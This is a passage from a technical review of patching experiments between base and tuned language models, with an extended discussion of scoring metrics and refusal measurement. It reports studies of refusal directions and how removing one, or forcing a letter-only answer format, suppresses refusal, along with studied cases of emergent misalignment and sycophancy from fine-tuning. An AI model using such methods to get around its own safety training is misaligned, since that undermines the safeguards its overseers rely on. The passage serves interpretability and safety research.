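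They then patched between the models. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned one, while states from the tuned model often failed in the base one. Both directions were denoising, because both were meant to restore the answer to a true statement, so the difference must come from the models. Du and colleagues conclude that tuned models can still use the base model's representations of facts but have also developed new ones. This seems plausible, although they show the cross-model results only as heat maps and give no success rates. The asymmetry also means that two models can store information at the same locations without their states being interchangeable.

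Refusal showed a different pattern in an experiment that used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's states or removes it, rather than copying states from a run. Du and colleagues computed this vector, the "refusal direction", as the difference between a model's average states on harmful and harmless requests. Adding the base Llama's own vector raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 59%. The same vector made the supervised fine-tuned model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but the fully instruction-tuned model refused only 8%. When given its own vector, the instruction-tuned model refused all of them. Removing the base model's vector left the instruction-tuned model refusing 95% of harmful requests, while removing its own left it refusing 1%. Earlier work by Kissane and others, which Du and colleagues cite, had found that refusal vectors do transfer from tuned models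 to base models.

### Patching the key-value cache

Loos and Eberle patched in both directions on a wider range of behaviours. They swapped the key-value cache, which stores a key and a value for each earlier token at every attention layer. The key helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the content they receive from it. In a standard transformer, earlier positions influence later ones only through keys and values, so swapping the cache separates the processing of the earlier text from the computation that produces the next token.

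Their "base" models were already instruction-tuned: Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each tuned model was one of these plus a narrow fine-tune, so the results do not directly describe what instruction tuning does to a pretrained model. For the fine-tunes, Loos and Eberle used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They trained each of the three models separately on 12 tasks, which fall into three groups:

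- Conventions: answering in German, writing only in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step even when the prompt asks for just the final number.
- Dispositions: agreeing with users' false claims (sycophancy), and broad misalignment that arises from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or enthusiasm for extreme sports.
- Capabilities: extracting shipping records into a house format, converting requests into a formal notation (semantic parsing), and transcribing written Georgian and Hungarian into phonetic symbols.

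The patches covered three ranges of tokens. The smallest patch replaced the cache for every prompt token except the last, the next included the last prompt token, and the largest also covered the answer tokens as they appeared. Even with the largest patch, the recipient used its own weights to process the current token and choose the next one. Each task had between 43 and 150 test prompts, with 20 sampled completions per prompt, so each reported rate is based on 860 to 3,000 answers.

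Two hybrids and two unpatched models make up a full truth table, with the cache and the generating weights in the roles of A and B. Loos and Eberle sort the behaviours accordingly:

| | Tuned model needs its own cache | Tuned model does not need its own cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuned cache is sufficient in the base model** | German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
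| **Tuned cache is insufficient** | Misalignment in the Qwen models when the patch omits the last prompt token | Record extraction, semantic parsing, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

Behaviours in the top right cell appear if either the cache or the weights come from the tuned model, while those in the bottom left cell require both. Most behaviours are in the other two cells, where one of the two factors determines whether the behaviour appears. Conventions and dispositions came mostly from the cache, and capabilities mostly from the weights in use during generation.

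Loos and Eberle suggest that this kind of fine-tuning acts like an instruction written into the model's representation of the prompt, activating something the base model can already do. An ordinary prompt can produce all four conventions. The parsing task is different because its 117 intents and 77 slot labels appear only in the training data, so the base model never learned them. Other researchers have shown that a cache can carry a new skill if it is trained to do so. The result therefore describes where ordinary fine-tuning puts a skill, not a limit on what a cache can hold.

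The table simplifies some partial results. Patching the tuned cache into the base model raised lowercase writing in Qwen2.5 to only about 48%, and patching in the other direction also had only a partial effect. Qwen2.5 trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. Patching its cache into a base model that otherwise gave none raised the rate to 4.8%, which is two thirds of the gap but a small number of answers. Llama already reasoned step by step at a noticeable rate before fine-tuning, which weakens the case for calling that behavior an OR. Phonetic transcription transferred in part.

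Semantic parsing shows how noising can mislead. The tuned models lost much of their parsing ability when given the base model's cache at every position, including the answer. However, 17% of completions in Qwen2.5, 34% in Llama and 41% in Qwen3.5 fell into endless repetition, often of a slot label or a closing bracket. Almost any serious damage will stop a model from producing an exact parse, so this loss is little evidence that the skill resides in the tuned models' own cache. Loops were largely absent elsewhere, and a model that graded fluency on the conventions and sycophancy gave average coherence scores of 97 to 99 out of 100. Denoising is less open to this objection when the behaviour is specific, since damage is unlikely to make a model start writing good German, for example.

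### A few tokens carry most of the effect

Loos and Eberle also extended the patch one token at a time, from the start of the prompt into the answer. At each step they compared the hybrid's next-token distributions with those of both unpatched models:

s = D_base / (D_base + D_tuned)

Here D is the average KL divergence from the hybrid to each model, so s is 0 when the hybrid matches the base model and 1 when it matches the tuned one. The score can also change because the hybrid moves away from both models, and it does not measure whether the behaviour appears in free generation.

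The jumps came at a few positions. In Qwen2.5, several behaviours moved most of the way towards the tuned model within the system prompt, especially at some template tokens and at the tokens that spell the model's name. The user's request added little. The template tokens between the request and the answer produced another shift, which was large for the dispositions and greatest at the last prompt token. Qwen3.5 has no system prompt in this setup, and almost the whole shift for conventions and dispositions came from the final template tokens. s was still only between 0.02 and 0.17 when the tuned cache covered everything up to the end of the user's request.

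These positions hold the same tokens in every training example, so fine-tuning can store a general change there that affects any answer. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that this is why misalignment spreads from a narrow training topic to unrelated questions. Loos and Eberle report that Zhao, Wu and colleagues restored aligned answers in misaligned fine-tunes by patching in the base model's cache at all positions before the user's query.

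Some evidence comes from model pairs that differ by general chat training. Loos and Eberle cite Minder and others, who used a chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else, and recovered much of the chat model's output distribution. Loos and Eberle also cite Lin and others, who reused base models' caches in the instruction-tuned versions and found that most of the models became more harmful.

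### How the training recipe changes the answer

The result for German depends on the learning rate used in fine-tuning, which sets the size of each weight update. Loos and Eberle retrained Qwen2.5 on the German task at different LoRA learning rates and patched every prompt token except the last. When they patched the tuned model into the base model, 78–97% of answers were in German at every rate from 10⁻⁶ to 2·10⁻⁴. When they patched the base model into the tuned model, the German disappeared at rates up to 10⁻⁵, the rate used in the main experiments, but remained in 64% of answers at 10⁻⁴ and 86% at 2·10⁻⁴.

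Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, followed the same curve at learning rates about eight times lower. When given the base model's cache, the tuned model still answered in German 60–62% of the time after training at 10⁻⁵, and 97% of the time after training at 3·10⁻⁵. At that highest rate, the tuned model's cache also stopped working well in the base model, which gave only 21% of its answers in German. The same behaviour can therefore depend on the cache after gentle training. After stronger training, either the cache or the generating weights can be enough to produce it, and after the strongest training it can depend mostly on the generating weights.

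The size of the LoRA update mattered only at higher learning rates. At 5·10⁻⁵, 10–17% of answers were still in German with the base cache for the smallest updates (rank 8 or below), compared with 65% for the largest (rank 512). At 10⁻⁵, German disappeared from the answers at every rank.

Results on the other tasks partly matched those for German. After full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Qwen2.5 and Llama kept 62–100% of the conventions and 45–80% of the sycophancy when patches covered only the prompt. After LoRA at the same learning rate, they kept 0–47% and 9–24%, respectively. The prompt patches, however, reduced misalignment from 5–8% to at most 2% even after full fine-tuning.

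The cache held the refusals of a LoRA fine-tune, but it may not hold an assistant's, because developers often update all the weights when they turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and they train on far more varied data. If redundant routes are common in assistants, patching only from the base model into the tuned one will not reveal states that could produce the behaviour by themselves.

### Reading the two directions together

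Several studies of narrow fine-tunes have patched only from the base model into the tuned model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) examines a model trained on financial advice whose misalignment had returned, at a rate of about 32%, despite a training penalty designed to block it. Inserting the base model's states at the prompt tokens, one layer at a time, reduced the misalignment without producing any incoherent answers, so the reduction is unlikely to be the result of general damage to the model. The paper describes this evidence as weak but consistent. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that behaviours tied to a particular system prompt weaken most when base states are inserted at the system prompt and the user header, while behaviours that generalize broadly depend more on the tokens that introduce the assistant's answer.

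These experiments show that the tuned model needs certain states to produce the behaviour. Testing whether the same states would produce it in the base model requires patching in the other direction, from the tuned model into the base model. Patching in both directions gives four possible pairs of outcomes. The guide below is for a behaviour that tuning added. For a behaviour that tuning removed, the two models swap roles throughout.

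- If tuned-into-base produces the behaviour and base-into-tuned removes it, the patched states largely decide whether it occurs, and either model's remaining computation can express it. German under gentle LoRA training is an example.
- If tuned-into-base produces the behaviour but base-into-tuned leaves it in place, the states are sufficient and the tuned model has another route, as in an OR circuit. An experimenter can look for that route by keeping the base states in the tuned model and replacing further components until the behaviour disappears.
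- If tuned-into-base fails but base-into-tuned removes the behaviour, the states may need help from something else that tuning changed, as in an AND circuit. Adding more tuned components to the base model should then make the behaviour appear at some point. The rival explanation is damage, so it is worth reading the hybrid's answers and checking that it can still do unrelated tasks.
- If neither patch has an effect, the behaviour probably depends on other positions or components, but the patched states could still play a part. Suppose a model refuses when A and B both have their tuned values, or when a third component D does. Patching A alone into the base model fails because B is missing, and removing A alone from the tuned model fails because D is still there. Only patches to several components at once would reveal A's role.

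## Scoring chosen tokens with logit difference and log-probability

Whether a patch seems to produce a behaviour, remove it or do nothing depends on the score. The cheapest scores need only one forward pass and look at one or two tokens in the model's next-token prediction. For a token a with logit s_a, one of these is its softmax probability p_a, and the other two are:

- log-probability: log p_a = s_a − log Σ_j exp(s_j)
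- logit difference from another token b: LD = s_a − s_b

The softmax denominator is a sum over the whole vocabulary, so it is the same for tokens a and b. It therefore cancels in log p_a − log p_b, which equals the logit difference.

### Why logits add up and probabilities do not

To compute a token's logit, the model normalizes the final residual stream and takes its dot product with that token's row of the unembedding matrix, also called the output head. The final residual stream is a sum of vectors c_1, c_2 and so on, one from the token's embedding and one from each component. With w_a for token a's row,

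LD = (w_a − w_b) · Norm(c_1 + c_2 + …)

Normalization divides the vector by its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If a patch leaves that size about the same, each component adds separately to the logit difference, and replacing one does not change what the others add. This applies only to a component's direct effect on the output, because a patch can also change what later layers compute.

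Probabilities don't add up in this way. Suppose a patch raises one token's logit by 2 and changes no other logit. The token's odds grow by the same factor, about 7.4, wherever they started, but the change in probability depends heavily on the starting point:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | +1.3 points | +1.99 |
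| 30% | 76% | +46 points | +0.93 |
| 98% | 99.7% | +1.7 points | +0.02 |

The logit difference from any other token rises by 2 in every row. The last row also shows that log-probability saturates, since raising a token's logit barely increases its log-probability once its probability is close to 1.

Scoring by probability can hide a patch's effect when comparing a base model with its tuned version, because the two often have probabilities near opposite ends of the scale. If the base model almost never refuses a request and the tuned model almost always does, a patch that shifts the logit difference by 2 barely changes the probability of refusal in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when metrics disagree. They also recommend computing several metrics, since each takes almost no compute compared with the forward pass.

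### How metrics changed the results within one model

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tests how much the choice of metric matters when patching between two prompts in one model. It also compares two ways of making the second prompt: adding random noise to the key tokens, as Meng and colleagues did, and swapping those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

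The factual recall experiment used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, and patched the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak nearly vanished with swapped tokens. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens.

The choice of metric affected which tokens seemed to matter most. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided by the total for its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping tokens, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. When they used noise instead, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the last token had the larger total effect under probability, but the middle tokens did under logit difference.

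Probability also missed a component that lowers the right answer. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda patched single attention heads on 500 prompts like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for negative effects meant below −0.027. After the swap, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head in layer 11 that was already known to work against the right answer scored −0.022, so it was not detected with probability, but it was with both logit difference and KL divergence.

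Probability has the same floor when patching between two models. Tuning might add some components that encourage refusal and others that suppress it. An experimenter who patches them one at a time into a base model that never refuses, and measures the probability of refusal, cannot detect the suppressing components because that probability is already near zero.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise distorts results by producing internal states that never occur in training. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but after noise was added, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Cross-model patching needs no noise, though a hybrid run can also give a layer input unlike its training input.

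### When a patch damages the model

A logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls, and a patch can cause the second simply by damaging the model. Suppose the logit of a refusing opening minus that of a complying one is −4 in the base model and 4 in the tuned model. A patch then disrupts the base model's state so badly that every token gets about the same logit. The difference is now about 0, so the recovery score is about (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5. The patch appears to close half the gap, even though the patched model would write gibberish.

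Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular risk because the recipient usually starts out confident in the wrong answer. They advise checking each token's log-probability separately. *Test, then Route* counts an answer as flipped only if the two answer tokens together hold at least 0.30 of the probability. It doesn't apply this threshold to its recovery score, so a graded result still needs the log-probability check.

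This kind of damage does not raise the log-probability of the right answer. But besides saturation, log-probability has another weakness: it rises when a patch raises the logits of the right and wrong answers equally relative to all other tokens, even though the logit difference stays the same.

### Choosing the two tokens

In ordinary patching, each of the two prompts supplies one of the tokens to compare, such as "Paris" and "Rome". With one prompt and two models, the experimenter has to find a pair of tokens whose logit difference distinguishes the models.

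For refusal, a common choice is the first word of a refusal against the first word of a compliant answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) takes the tokens that most often begin a given model's refusals. For Llama 3 and Gemma the set R contains only "I", and for Qwen it contains "I" and "As" (from "As an AI"). Instead of picking one compliant word, the score compares R with the rest of the vocabulary:

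log Σ_(t in R) p_t − log Σ_(t not in R) p_t

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares eight refusing tokens, including "Sorry" and "cannot", with eight compliant ones, including "Sure" and "Step". It then repeats the measurement with 16 sets of control tokens to test whether components specifically promote refusal or just write large vectors.

The first token of an answer is an imperfect sign of refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) examined answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, "I" began 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other answers. But they identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which almost guarantees that the first figure is high. In Qwen3 8B, "I" or "As" began 94.4% of 375 refusals and 0.8% of 28,969 other answers, so about 40% of the answers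 that began with either word were not refusals.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides a harder test, using labels for full answers from the tuned Llama 3.2 3B. About 88% of refusals opened with "I can't", but the log-probability of that opening ranked a random refused prompt above a random answered one only 76% of the time.

These figures all describe tuned models. A base model may well follow a request with "I" because it is writing more of the user's text, so an opener needs checking in both models. Comparing "I" with "Sure" also cancels the effect of any component that raises both equally. The comparison could therefore miss what may be the largest change from tuning, which is that the model starts to answer instead of continuing the user's text.

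A labelled answer pair avoids the guesswork because the prompt names the permitted answers. Du and colleagues used "TRUE" and "FALSE", and put four solved examples before each statement to show even a base model what form the answer should take. This works for behaviours that fit a forced choice, but the format can suppress the behaviour under study. When Epifantsev and colleagues told Llama to reply with only the letter of the right option, the probability of "I" fell from about 0.5 to 0.05 on questions it usually refused in open-ended form. A patching experiment that scored the letters would therefore measure how the model retrieves hazardous knowledge, not how it refuses.

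Their work also shows that probability and log-probability can rank the same changes differently. Disabling ten attention heads that favour the answer letters lowered the correct letter's probability from 0.77 to about 0.64 and raised that of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05. The letter's change was about three times as large as that of "I" in percentage points, but only about a tenth as large in log-probability.

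### The first position where the models disagree

Zhou takes the token pair from the models' predictions. Both models receive the same plain prompt, and Zhou compares their most probable next tokens. If these match, Zhou appends the token to the text and compares again. At the first disagreement, the tuned model's token becomes t⁺ and the base model's becomes t⁻. The score is the logit of t⁺ minus the logit of t⁻.

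Scoring the two models' preferred tokens at their first disagreement works on any prompt where they eventually disagree, without a list of refusal words or a special answer format. The preceding text is identical for both models, and each prefers a different next token. These positions are atypical, though, because the models always disagree there. Zhou's main result, an interaction between earlier and later layers, was only 56% as large at random later disagreements, and 3% as large when the same two tokens were scored before the models diverged.

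Many disagreements between the models may be uninteresting. *Nudging* (2024) compares base models with their aligned versions and finds that they disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) searched for the positions with the highest KL divergence between two models' predictions. In its examples, the models differed on whether to put one dollar sign or two around a formula, and whether to format an option's title with hash marks or bold type. The search did not find more interesting differences in behaviour.

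The mix of scored tokens can create a false difference between layers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, disturbed the early or late layers of single instruction-tuned models and measured how well the models predicted the token three places ahead. Early layers seemed to matter especially for maths solutions, compared with Wikipedia text. Whitespace caused this result. It made up 8–10% of the scored tokens in the maths and under 3% in the Wikipedia text. With their late layers disturbed, the models predicted a single space at most positions in the maths, which raised their accuracy on whitespace there from about 0.02 to 0.79–0.95. Excluding whitespace reversed the sign of the overall result in all three models that Li and colleagues broke down by token type.

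That was an ablation study, but patching at first disagreements could produce the same error if, for example, prompts about code mostly yield line breaks and prompts about medicine mostly yield words. Reporting the effect separately for each token type would reveal the error.

### One output head for every run

A logit depends on both the residual stream and the output head, and tuning can change both. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared every weight tensor (a stored array of weights) before and after instruction tuning. All 291 tensors changed in Llama 3.1 8B, as did 337 of 339 in Qwen2.5 7B; the two unchanged tensors were small bias vectors. The final normalization and output head therefore differ between the base and tuned versions of both models.

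*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds that tuning leaves the output head of Gemma 2 2B almost unchanged but substantially rearranges that of Qwen2.5 1.5B, where some directions that had grouped brackets and punctuation now group words from several languages. The comparison may exaggerate the effect on logits because it uses singular vectors, which a small change in the weights can reshuffle.

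He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, split the change in a logit between two checkpoints into three terms, where h is the final state after normalization:

Δs_a = Δh · w_a + h · Δw_a + Δh · Δw_a

The terms come from the change in the state, the change in the output head, and both changes together. He and colleagues studied checkpoints from pretraining, where the output head probably changes far more than it does in instruction tuning, but their example still shows what can go wrong. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B's final state on "The keys to the cabinet" favours "is" with the output head from that step, and the correct "are" with the finished model's output head.

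In cross-model patching, the hybrid normally uses the recipient's output head, while the unpatched donor uses its own. Even a patch that replaces the entire final residual stream may therefore not reach a recovery score of 1. Passing the final state of every run, patched or not, through one model's normalization and output head fixes this. Zhou used the tuned model's in the main analysis, where the interaction averaged 1.680 logits over five pairs, and got 1.704 when repeating the analysis with the base model's. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), which transplants weights between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, reports the same overall pattern with either output head, although some accuracies changed.

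A drawback of sharing an output head is that one of the two unpatched models no longer makes exactly its own predictions. At a first disagreement, the base model scored with the tuned model's output head might not prefer the token it would choose with its own.

### Comparing against the same token

The choice of comparator, the token whose logit a score subtracts, matters as much as the choice of the token whose logit it adds. Zhou encountered this when comparing two fine-tunes of the same base model. Both learned to give identical answers in four formats, one from ordinary instructions and the other from invented codes such as "::DAX::". The score was the logit of the correct first token minus the logit of the base model's most probable wrong token.

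Zhou initially used each fine-tune's own prompt to choose which wrong token to subtract. Because the prompts differed, the two fine-tunes had the same wrong token in only 2 of 468 paired events, so a difference between their scores could have come from subtracting different tokens. Before pooling the results, Zhou switched both fine-tunes to the base model's top wrong token under a reference prompt with no instruction or code. The one run that had used the old rule needed only rescoring, because the change didn't affect its targets, trained models or hybrid states.

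As a further check, Zhou scored the correct token's logit alone. With the shared comparator, the interaction was larger in the fine-tune trained on codes by 5.56 logits for Qwen3 4B and 4.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. Without a comparator, it was still larger, by 2.15 and 4.13 logits. The direction of the result therefore doesn't depend on the comparator, but more than half of the difference in Qwen came from it, compared with almost none in Llama. The lower Qwen figure isn't necessarily the better one, because a single logit also changes when all logits move together.

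### Scoring whole answers

Comparing only the first token sometimes fails to distinguish two answers. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 125 and 132 begin with the same token, so their first-token logit difference is always zero. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches between two inputs to a single vision-language model, therefore adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each number. The difference between the two sums replaces the logit difference in the recovery score.

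With longer answers, length can dominate the sum, since each token adds a negative number. If the tokens in two answers have an average log-probability of −1.5, a 20-token answer scores −30 and a 60-token answer scores −90. The shorter answer scores 60 higher, although both are equally predictable per token. Length also distorts patching effects. A patch that raises every token's log-probability by 0.1 adds 2 to the short answer's score and 6 to the long one's, so it appears to shift the model's preference by 4 toward the long answer. *Alignment is Localized* uses unnormalized sums, so its mean effects of about 160 are hard to interpret without the lengths of the answers.

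Dividing each sum by the number of tokens corrects for length but can hide a large effect on one important token. Suppose a patch raises the log-probability of a refusal's first token by 5 and changes nothing else. The average rises by 0.5 if the refusal has 10 tokens and by only 0.05 if it has 100, even though the first token largely determines whether the model refuses. Cutting both answers to the same length reduces both the length bias and this dilution, and reporting the first token separately shows its effect directly.

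The score also depends on who wrote the answers. Answers from a preference dataset may be improbable under both models, in which case the margin partly reflects wording that neither would produce. Answers written by the two models are more realistic, but each model tends to assign higher probability to its own text, which creates a gap in the score before any patching.

Zhou tested short continuations of this kind on four tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, feeding the hybrids up to eight tokens written by the tuned model and by the base model. In the events that reached eight tokens, the interaction grew from 1.17 at the first token to 2.71 over the whole continuation. It was 0.87 with shuffled continuations, so most of the 2.71 depended on text that fitted the prompt. The continuations were fixed in advance, and Zhou does not treat the results as evidence of what the hybrids would write on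 their own.

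## Scoring whole distributions and behaviour with KL divergence and refusal rate

A logit difference depends on only two tokens, or two small groups of tokens, out of a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so it may look normal even when a patch makes some other token the most likely. KL divergence covers the whole next-token distribution. Refusal rate is instead measured by classifying the text that the model goes on to write.

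### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit, because a term grows without bound as Q_i approaches zero while P_i does not. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Each term is weighted by P_i, so swapping P and Q generally changes the value.

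KL(tuned ‖ hybrid) is large when the hybrid gives little probability to tokens that the tuned model favours. KL(hybrid ‖ tuned) is large when the hybrid favours tokens that the tuned model would almost never choose. In an invented example, the tuned model gives two refusing openers a probability of 0.495 each and leaves 0.01 for everything else:

| Hybrid | Opener 1 | Opener 2 | Everything else | KL(tuned ‖ hybrid) | KL(hybrid ‖ tuned) |
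|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses one opener | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Drifts to other tokens | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The last column is the better choice for experimenters who mainly worry that patches damage the model. If a paper reports "KL" without giving the direction, readers can't tell which kind of error dominates.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the choice of direction. It averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint, so it is symmetric and at most log 2. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) rescales it to a 0–100 scale and uses it to compare a DeepSeek model running on its own cache with the same model running on another version's cache. The score registered changes even where both runs picked the same token. It was also higher when the model had to retrieve a fact from a long text than when it continued ordinary prose,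 so this score, like any other, depends on the choice of prompts.

### Choosing the reference

KL divergence is measured against a reference model, either the donor or the recipient. Distance from the donor shows how much of the gap remains. Distance from the recipient shows how much the patch changed, but it is also large when the patch breaks the model. Loos and Eberle used a normalized position that combines both distances. This position also moves when a hybrid drifts away from both models, a problem that reporting the two distances separately avoids.

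Percentages of KL are also easy to misread, because KL grows roughly with the square of the distance in logits near the reference. A hybrid whose logits have moved halfway to the donor's has therefore removed about three quarters of the divergence.

KL also picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose the tuned model begins its refusals with "I" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 30% of the time, and a patch swaps these two probabilities. The chance of a refusal is still 90%, but KL(tuned ‖ hybrid) is 0.21. Another patch keeps the two-to-one ratio but cuts the chance of a refusal from 90% to 60%, which gives a KL of 0.23. The two scores are nearly equal, although the first patch changes only the wording and the second removes a third of the refusals. Adding up the probabilities of the refusing tokens before computing KL fixes this case, giving 0 and 0.23. Over a long answer, though, nobody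 can list in advance every token that matters only for style or formatting.

KL's breadth also helps when some components work against the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an analysis can seem to recover all of a model's performance by finding half of the helpful components and leaving out all the harmful ones. KL counts deviations in either direction, so it reveals the omission. It also suits experiments meant to reproduce a whole model. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) swaps layers between models of different sizes, and choosing the swaps by KL to the teacher model gave the most consistent results. Perplexity came fairly close, and similarity of final activations did much worse.

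### Averaging over the tokens of an answer

For a long answer, experimenters usually compute KL at each token under teacher forcing and take the mean. That mean can hide where the models differ. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) instead averages separately at each position k, over all answers long enough to have one:

KL(k) = mean over answers of KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

Here x is the prompt and y_<k is the answer before position k. Earlier work found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* trains models to reason about safety, and their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the answers on safety data and low on general data. The paper did not use patching, but plotting the same divergence by position for a hybrid would show whether a patch changes only the start of the answer.

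*DistillCache* (2026), which is about saving memory within one model, argues that KL gives the most weight to positions where the reference is nearly certain. This is true for equal changes in probability. Lowering a token from 0.99 to 0.90 adds 0.071 nats to the KL, while lowering one from 0.50 to 0.41 adds 0.016. For equal changes in logits, uncertain positions get more weight. Lowering a token's logit by one adds 0.007 nats if its probability was 0.99 and 0.12 if it was 0.50. Components add to logits, so a patch with a small effect may raise KL mostly where the model was undecided. But if a patch overturns a near-certain prediction, that position will still dominate the average.

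### Base activations in a chat model's upper layers

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used KL to measure how much of the difference between Gemma 2 2B and its chat version a set of learned features captures. The features came from a crosscoder, a network that rewrites the activations of both models as sums of a few entries from one shared dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has one direction for the base model and another for the chat model. They trained it on the residual stream at layer 13, the middle of the network, and tested the latents as follows:

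1. Run both models on a chat whose reply the chat model wrote.
2. Pass the base model's layer-13 activations through the chat model's remaining layers, and compute KL(hybrid ‖ chat). This is the baseline.
3. Add the chat-model directions of some latents to the base activations, each scaled by how active it is, and run the upper layers again.
4. Score the latents by how far KL falls below the baseline.

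The baseline patches base-model activations into the tuned model, so the gap reflects only the changes tuning made in the lower half of the network, and only to the extent that the tuned model's upper half responds to them. Latents that closed the whole gap would still not capture the changes tuning made in the upper half.

Over 512 chats, KL was more than three times as high on the second to tenth tokens of the reply as over full replies. Adding all the latents lowered it by 78% on those early tokens and by 59% over full replies. Minder and colleagues also added only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct. This leftover worked slightly better than the latents over full replies but far worse on the early tokens. The crosscoder evidently captured how replies begin better than how they continue.

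The experiment also tested a popular way of finding chat-specific features, which is to look for latents whose base-model direction has almost no length. In a crosscoder that keeps only the most active latents, the half of the latents that ranked highest on this measure cut early KL by 50%, and the lowest half by 6%. In a crosscoder trained with the older method, a penalty on total activity, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Minder and colleagues had already found, by checking the latents against both models' activations, that the measure was unreliable in the older kind of crosscoder, and the KL test confirmed that it was a product of the training penalty.

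Their template-token patch left a KL of 0.507 on the early tokens and 0.239 over full replies, about as good as the top half of the latents.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) kept the same baseline in a follow-up, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, and compared the crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder, a similar dictionary for a single set of activations. They trained the autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. The crosscoder's reconstruction recovered 60% of the KL gap, and so did the error it left. The autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 88%, and its error recovered 30%. Each reconstruction and its error add up exactly to the full difference in activations, but the shares they recover sum to 120% for the crosscoder and 118% for the autoencoder. KL's curvature produces totals above 100% when both parts push the output the same way,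 so recovering 60% of the KL gap does not mean recovering 60% of what tuning changed.

Dumas and colleagues also find tentative evidence that some of the activation difference does not affect behaviour. Their autoencoder explained 82% of the variance in its input, compared with 91% for one trained on the chat model's activations alone, yet it recovered more of the KL gap. The two percentages describe different inputs, so they are only loosely comparable.

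### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Refusal rate is the fraction of prompts whose answers count as refusals, and the hard part is deciding which answers count. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) gave its annotators a workable definition, under which an answer is a refusal if the assistant declines the central request, explicitly or implicitly. An answer that attempts the request with warnings, or reports that the request is impossible, is not a refusal.

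The refusal detector that needs the least compute searches the answer for phrases such as "I cannot". It gives the same result every time, but it misses refusals that are worded differently. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. Of the answers the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. At those rates, a model that refuses half of its prompts would appear to refuse only 30% of them. Phrase matching works better when refusals follow a formula. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on answers to XSTest, a set of mostly harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Phrase matching agreed with human annotators 90.0% of the time, and a trained classifier, WildGuard, agreed with them 96.3% of the time.

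Experimenters can avoid generating text by summing the first-token probabilities of a model's usual refusal openers, the set R from the previous section. *SDialog* (2025) shows why this can work. For harmful requests, the tuned Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token, while its openings for harmless requests were much more varied. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* uses this sum for speed, but calls generating and reading the full answer the most accurate method. On multiple-choice questions, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores badly misrepresented what tuned models went on to write, and warned against relying on them, especially where refusal is likely.

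A trained classifier or a general language model acting as judge can read the whole answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) cautions that ready-made classifiers may not fit the way a given application refuses, and that a judge's prompt may need revision. The judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) matched human decisions on 95 of 100 answers. But in *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human annotators found a substantive answer in 136 of 500 responses that a small judge model had labelled as refusals. A cost model, like the one Chen and colleagues used, gives each answer a graded safety score instead of a label.

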